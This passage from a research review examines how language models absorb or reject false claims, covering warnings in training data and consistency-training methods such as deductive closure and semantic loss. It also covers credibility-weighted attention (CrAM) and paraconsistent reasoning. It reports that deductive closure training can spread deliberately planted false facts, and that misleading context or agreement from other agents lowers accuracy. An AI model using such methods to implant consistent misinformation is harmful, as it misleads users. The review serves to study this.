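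A model can sometimes reject an implausible story without any warning. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, such as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents didn't make this response noticeably more common. The researchers now suspect that training was too weak in those runs, so the example shows only that a model can store a story as fiction.

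Retracted scientific papers are a more worrying case, because journals often leave the text online with a short notice at the top. In rough early tests, models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. These tests can't establish that the models learned the findings despite the notice, because their training data may also have included copies without it or news reports about the paper.

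### Why labels help and warnings fail

The table sets out three differences that might explain why source labels affected learning when warnings did so little.

| Experiment | Phase of training | Text about each fact | Place of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | From scratch | 100 or more short biographies | Before the text |
| Gao and colleagues | Pretraining | Whatever the web contains | Before the text |
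| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | One definition, with or without related questions | Start of the definition |
| Mayne and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Many documents about one claim | Before, after and between sentences |

The phase of training can't be the whole explanation, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used fine-tuning and their tags had an effect. Fine-tuning may still matter in combination with the amount of text. In pretraining, a page that said Sheeran won the race would appear alongside many that named Lyles. To predict all of them well, a model would have to track which kind of page it was reading. In *Negation Neglect*, each model trained on many documents about a single claim, usually with no other version of the claim to predict. The corrections and the half-and-half mixture both added another version, and both reduced belief.

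Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags also differed in whether the definitions they marked helped the model answer later questions. The warnings about Sheeran made no such distinction, because every document carried one and nothing in the training data depended on whether the model followed it.

Placement also matters. An address at the top of a page can help a model predict the page, so training encourages the model to learn what the address means. A warning at the top leaves the false sentences unchanged, and the model still trains on them word for word. Putting "not" inside the sentence changes the words the model has to predict. Even this may not be enough for small models. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" in place of random tags, their model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on names, but not when tested on facts such as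 where the person had lived.

The experiments also define success differently. A label counts as helpful if a model learns more from one group of documents than from another, or learns faster overall, while a warning succeeds only if the model doesn't come to believe the claim. The results don't contradict each other, because a model could learn more from Wikipedia than from 4chan and still pick up a falsehood repeated often enough on 4chan. But they weaken the idea, which Joshi and colleagues also proposed, that models learn in pretraining which kinds of text to believe. Mayne and colleagues conclude that any such ability must be weaker or narrower than one might expect.

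Models may have seen too few examples, since few documents on the web are interrupted by warnings that their own claims are false. Mayne and colleagues suggest pretraining a model on such documents about many different facts, alongside others that consistently describe the same claims as false, so that it can learn what the warnings mean. A small version of this experiment gave mixed or negative results. They also haven't ruled out that their fine-tuning method contributes. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Making the added set larger didn't change the result, but they didn't test training all the weights.

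## Methods that improve the two skills

Warnings in the training text do little to stop a model from learning a falsehood, so researchers have tried other ways to build the two skills. They try to improve consistency by training models on the consequences of statements, penalising contradictory probabilities, or rewarding correct answers to related questions. Most attempts to improve the handling of sources give the model a rating for each document.

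Both kinds of method can raise a score without improving the skill. A model can become more consistent by changing correct answers to match a mistake, as in Kassner's example of a model that labels poodles as birds with wings. If a rating comes from outside the model, the answers may improve while the model gets no better at judging evidence.

### Training on consequences

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, start with a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it, then estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program picks the most probable set of true/false labels that is logically consistent:

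$$T^* = \arg\max_{T\ \text{consistent}}\ \prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is a statement, $t_j$ is its label in the set $T$, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to that label. Finally, the model trains on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the seed is "Statins cause memory loss" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model gives 0.2 to an implication, "Memory loss is more common on statins than on a placebo", and 0.7 to a contradiction, "Statins have no effect on memory". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so the product of the probabilities is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the implication can be labelled false and the contradiction true, which are their more likely labels, and the product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. The second product is larger, so the program labels the seed false, even though the model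 gave it a probability of 0.6.

The consistency check compares each statement only with the seed. If the seed is false, the program would therefore accept both of the other statements as true, even though they contradict each other.

The last step is ordinary next-token prediction on the selected statements, so the method changes the training text but not the training objective. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that some factual errors come from limits of training algorithms, not of training data. Their results are at least as consistent with limits in the data, since the method works by adding consequences that ordinary text leaves out.

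Training that started from seed claims Llama 2 7B wrote itself raised the model's accuracy at judging claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Training only on the seeds it already rated as likely gave 80.0%, which is not significantly worse. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice on those seeds, and little from logic.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. In one pair, the true claim was that the actress Zendaya was raised in the US, and the false one was that she was raised in Scotland. The last column of this table is calculated from their overall accuracy figures.

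| Method | Both labelled correctly | Both called true | Both called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 36.8% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| Training on seeds only | 47.6% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| Training with implications and contradictions | 49.6% | 19.2% | 27.6% |

After training, the model accepted both claims in a contradictory pair much less often. This was partly because it called more claims false in general, and a model that rejected every claim would never accept two contradictory ones. But the share of pairs with both labels correct also rose by about 13 points, so the improvement is real.

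The method also reduces the reversal curse. After ordinary fine-tuning on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model could name that parent's child 2.2% of the time. With generated implications, this rose to 48.3%. For descriptions of people, accuracy in the reverse direction reached only 10.7% or 15.7%, depending on the order used in training.

A serious weakness of this approach is that it can spread false facts through a model's other answers, just as it spreads true ones. In another test, researchers taught the model ten deliberately false facts at a time and asked questions that depended on their consequences. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the intended answer 0.7% of the time, and the best version of the new method did so 41.7% of the time. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use the method to create models that spread consistent misinformation.

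They also prove that training on self-written text can improve accuracy if enough of the model's answers to seed questions are right and seeing a correct related answer helps it enough on new questions. For example, if at least 80% of the seed answers are right, seeing a correct related answer must raise the model's chance of answering a new question correctly by a quarter on average, say from 40% to 50%. The proof covers a simplified version of the method with no consistency check, so the result depends on mostly correct seed answers rather than on logic. Those answers may be mostly wrong on a subject where the model has learned a popular myth.

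### A penalty for contradictions

Researchers can also add a penalty for inconsistency to the training loss. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a penalty that treats a model's probabilities as independent coin tosses and rises as the results become less likely to obey a logical rule. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tunes language models with this penalty to produce LoCo-LMs.

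If a model gives a claim the probability $p$ and its negation the probability $q$, exactly one of them should hold, so the penalty is

$$L = -\log\big(p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big)$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, the probability that exactly one holds is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, and the penalty is about 1.08. Lowering $q$ to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.82 and cuts the penalty to 0.20.

The penalty would also be 0.20 if the model instead gave the claim 0.1 and its negation 0.9. The formula does not depend on which one is true. If training could adjust $p$ and $q$ separately, it would at first lower both, with $q$ falling twice as fast. Once $q$ dropped below 0.5, $p$ would start to rise. The model would therefore end up with whichever belief it held more strongly at the start, right or wrong.

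The penalty also discourages justified uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent, but their penalty is 0.65, more than three times that for 0.9 and 0.1. A model can therefore reduce the penalty just by becoming more certain. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model became more certain when it was trained for coherence with a different method.

For a rule such as "If an albatross is a bird, it is an animal", a model can avoid the penalty by assigning a high probability to the conclusion or a low probability to the claim that an albatross is a bird. Training therefore needs to include some known facts. LoCo-LMs trained with such facts were more consistent and more accurate than Macaw-Large, the original question-answering model, even on subjects absent from training. They also did better than a version of ConCoRD, which corrects a model's answers after it gives them.

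LoCo-LMs had the clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when only 5% to 10% of the facts were available for training, where they did better on consequences they hadn't seen. With 75% of the facts, the ordinary model could learn many consequences directly. LoCo-LMs matched it on consequences but did worse on premises, perhaps because a model can satisfy an if-then rule by treating its premise as unlikely.

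The penalty may not help much where rules connect answers only loosely. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) applied it to 18 prediction tasks that didn't involve a language model's answers. Even with the correct rules, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rose by no more than 0.02. The gain was 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku, where the rules exclude almost every way of filling the grid.

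### Training for correct answers

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly, without a penalty for contradictions. Their 4,000 examples from Freebase were divided equally among facts, negated facts, "and" queries and "or" queries, with relevant facts in the context. A model that answers a query and all its parts correctly can't be inconsistent, so improving accuracy should also improve consistency. Averaged over three models and three databases, accuracy rose from 69% to 88% and consistency from 74% to 88%, including on two databases not used in training.

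The improvement carried over unevenly to new kinds of query. Ghosh and colleagues tested longer combinations of "and" and "or", and queries with their halves swapped. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, database and query type, but consistency rose in only 12. On one longer type of query, Gemma 2B's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% while its consistency fell from 97% to 80%. Evidently, many of its earlier answers had been consistent but wrong. The improvement carried over better to statements that something exists and to chains of two relations, where all three models became more consistent.

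A model can score high on consistency and still be mostly wrong. "Not ($p$ or $q$)" is logically equivalent to "not $p$ and not $q$". Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B answered yes to both forms every time, so it was 100% consistent but only 25% accurate. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 99% and lowered consistency slightly, to 98%. The training set for this experiment included some examples of this rule, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could apply an unseen one.

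Gemma 2B showed a similar pattern on claims written in ordinary English. It gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation 95% of the time, but only 73% of its answers were correct, so it must have got both wrong in about a quarter of the pairs. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 95% but consistency only to 96%, so measuring consistency alone would have missed most of the improvement.

Training for correct answers avoids rewarding consistent mistakes, but it requires knowing the correct answers. In these experiments they were easy to determine, because a fact counted as true if the context listed it. Telling larger models to say yes if the fact was in the context and no otherwise made them more consistent on simple facts. GPT-4o's consistency rose from 91% to 98%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 53% to 99%. The same instruction made Llama 2 7B less consistent.

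### Neighbouring facts

A model that answers a question correctly every time may still change its answer under slight pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

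They then tested whether related knowledge makes an answer more stable. For a question about which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the neighbouring facts could include other parts of that mathematician's career. Their score is

$$S = \hat{p}_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

where $\hat{p}_0$ is how often the model answers the original question correctly and $\hat{p}_i$ is how often it answers the $i$-th of $m$ neighbouring questions correctly. If it never gets one of the neighbours right, the score is zero.

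Under pressure from other agents, the ordinary Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. Xu and colleagues also developed a training method that teaches a model to keep a belief stable across contexts. They report that newly learned facts were about 30% less fragile with this method than with other training methods.

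False answers that agree with one another would score zero, because the neighbouring answers have to be correct. The score is therefore closer to a measure of accuracy than of consistency, and calculating it doesn't involve comparing the answers with one another. Stability isn't always desirable either. Xu and colleagues used only facts that don't change over time, but a model that learned to hold on to its beliefs in general might also resist a good document that corrects an outdated belief.

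### Reasoning despite contradictions

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and build a system that can reason despite the model's contradictions. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets a reasoner prove anything. For example, if Valium is addictive, then the statement "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese" is true. If Valium is also not addictive, the moon must be made of cheese. Their system uses a paraconsistent logic, which blocks this kind of argument, so a contradiction about Valium affects only conclusions that depend on it.

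The system asks the model two separate questions about each basic claim: whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it.

| | Can refute it | Cannot refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify it** | Contradiction | Accept |
| **Cannot verify it** | Reject | No answer |

Software stores each result, so the model can't change its answer halfway through an argument. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic keeps its formal guarantees when a language model supplies the basic claims. These guarantees cover the reasoning steps but don't ensure that the claims are true.

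The two-question method was tested on general and scientific knowledge, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It classed about 30% of the claims as contradictions. Asking two questions raised macro-F1 by about six points on a scale of 100 compared with asking once whether a claim was true, but it took about twice as long and left 46% of the claims without a verdict. Its score excludes those claims, whereas the single-question score covers every claim. Skipping hard questions raises almost any system's score, so a fairer comparison would let the single-question method also skip the 46% of claims it was least certain about.

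In a demonstration about drug safety, Allen and colleagues wrote 228 statements, including some deliberately false rules such as "All benzodiazepines are nonaddictive". The system derived 712 more statements and checked them with GPT-4o. It flagged 92 contradictions, including the conclusion that Valium, a benzodiazepine, isn't addictive. It could still reason about the other drugs.

This method limits the effects of contradictions but doesn't resolve them, so someone still has to decide which side is right. It also can't detect a mistake that the rules and the model share. If both wrongly classified a drug as safe for children, the system would accept the claim without a warning.

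### Turning down attention to a document

A model reads its context through attention heads, components that weight earlier tokens when computing the next one. CrAM, a method from Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, reduces the weight of documents with low credibility scores. It first uses 100 example questions to find the heads that contribute most to wrong answers when one document is false. In those heads, it multiplies the attention to every token of document $i$ by

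$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(s)}{\max(s) - \min(s)}$$

where $s_i$ is the document's credibility score, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The rest of the model stays the same.

The formula always gives the lowest-scoring document a multiplier of zero and the highest-scoring one a multiplier of 1, regardless of their actual scores. The selected heads therefore give no weight to a document rated 8 out of 10 if the only other one is rated 9, but give full weight to a document rated 2 if the only other one is rated 1.

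Deng and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with four relevant Wikipedia passages and one false document. These are the shares of exact answers from Llama 3 8B:

| Documents and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Four good documents only | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| One false document added, no scores | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-3.5 scores stated in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
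| Documents with low GPT-3.5 scores removed | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| CrAM with GPT-3.5 scores | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| CrAM with known labels as scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |

With perfect scores, the model did slightly better than it did without the false document. Deng and colleagues suggest that the false documents gave away some answers by denying them, for example by saying that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

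The best results require knowing in advance which document is false. When GPT-3.5 supplied the scores, most of the gain came from having scores at all, since removing low-scoring documents worked nearly as well as CrAM, which was 1.4 to 4.5 points better across all the models and datasets. GPT-3.5 had also written the false documents, in the style of news stories, so telling them from Wikipedia passages may have been easier than judging real web pages.

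CrAM therefore relies on whoever or whatever assigns the scores to judge credibility. On the statin question, if a rater scored a regulator's label slightly higher than a university's news release, the selected heads would give no weight to the news release, which has the better evidence.

Ratings of publishers have the same limitation. On the real claims in CONFACT, Ge and colleagues found that adding background information about the media outlets helped in some setups. In the Paul Pogba example, a model told that the Iranian agency is unreliable and the BBC is reliable could choose between their reports without comparing what they said. Such notes can help a user get the right answer, but they don't show that the model can judge an outlet nobody has rated. The gains can also be tiny. In *ConflictScore*, trust ratings raised the TruthfulQA result only from 85.03 to 85.19.

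Researchers could better test whether a method has taught judgement by removing the ratings after training. The model would then have to choose between unfamiliar documents from the same publisher that differ only in the quality of the study.

### Why reasoning models do better

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes on many consistency tests, and one possible reason is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This training rewards correct final answers rather than consistency, but a solution that contradicts itself usually ends in a wrong answer. Training may therefore encourage habits such as checking each new step against earlier ones.

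Another possibility is that the model benefits from more computation when it answers. It can process the question further with each token it writes, and it can unpack a triple negation one layer at a time.

Existing results suggest that computation matters but may not be enough. More reasoning effort greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency, while a prompt to think step by step did almost nothing. Ghosh and colleagues had more success with such a prompt on Llama 2 7B. Two worked examples with explanations raised its consistency from 76% to 86%, whereas two examples without explanations lowered it to 58%. Fine-tuning raised it to 94%.

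Xu and colleagues compared the ordinary version of a Qwen3 model with a version trained to reason. The reasoning version lost less accuracy under pressure from other agents, but the comparison can't establish why, because that version both had different training and wrote more before answering. It also declined to answer some questions on which its related knowledge was weak, and the accuracy figures exclude refusals.

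A cleaner experiment would test one model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same limit on how much it could write.

| | Must answer at once | May write up to 2,000 tokens first |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | Starting point | Effect of computation alone |
| **After reinforcement learning** | Effect of training alone | Effect of both |

If the trained model were more consistent than the untrained one even when it had to answer immediately, training would have changed more than the length of its reasoning. If the untrained model did as well when it could write as much, the extra computation would explain the advantage. If extra tokens helped only the trained model, training would have taught it to use them. The researchers should also train another copy of the untrained model by next-token prediction on correct solutions to the same tasks. If that copy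 did as well as the trained model, the improvement would be due to the tasks and solutions rather than to reinforcement learning.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model will follow every consistency rule. In the forecasting study described earlier, reinforcement learning reduced violations of the conjunction rule but increased violations of the negation rule. Developers could add a reward for agreement between related answers, but a model could earn it by being consistently wrong unless the reward also depended on correctness.

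Training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, gives a model little practice at discounting bad sources, because these problems rarely come with unreliable documents. This may be why the reasoning models in the SMeL Test did clearly better at resolving contradictions but not at ignoring a dubious source when it was the only one.

Developers could create tasks in which relying on weak evidence leads to a wrong answer that a program can detect. Some of these tasks would need to be like the statin question, where the official page has the weaker evidence. Otherwise, a model could earn most of the reward by always trusting official publishers.
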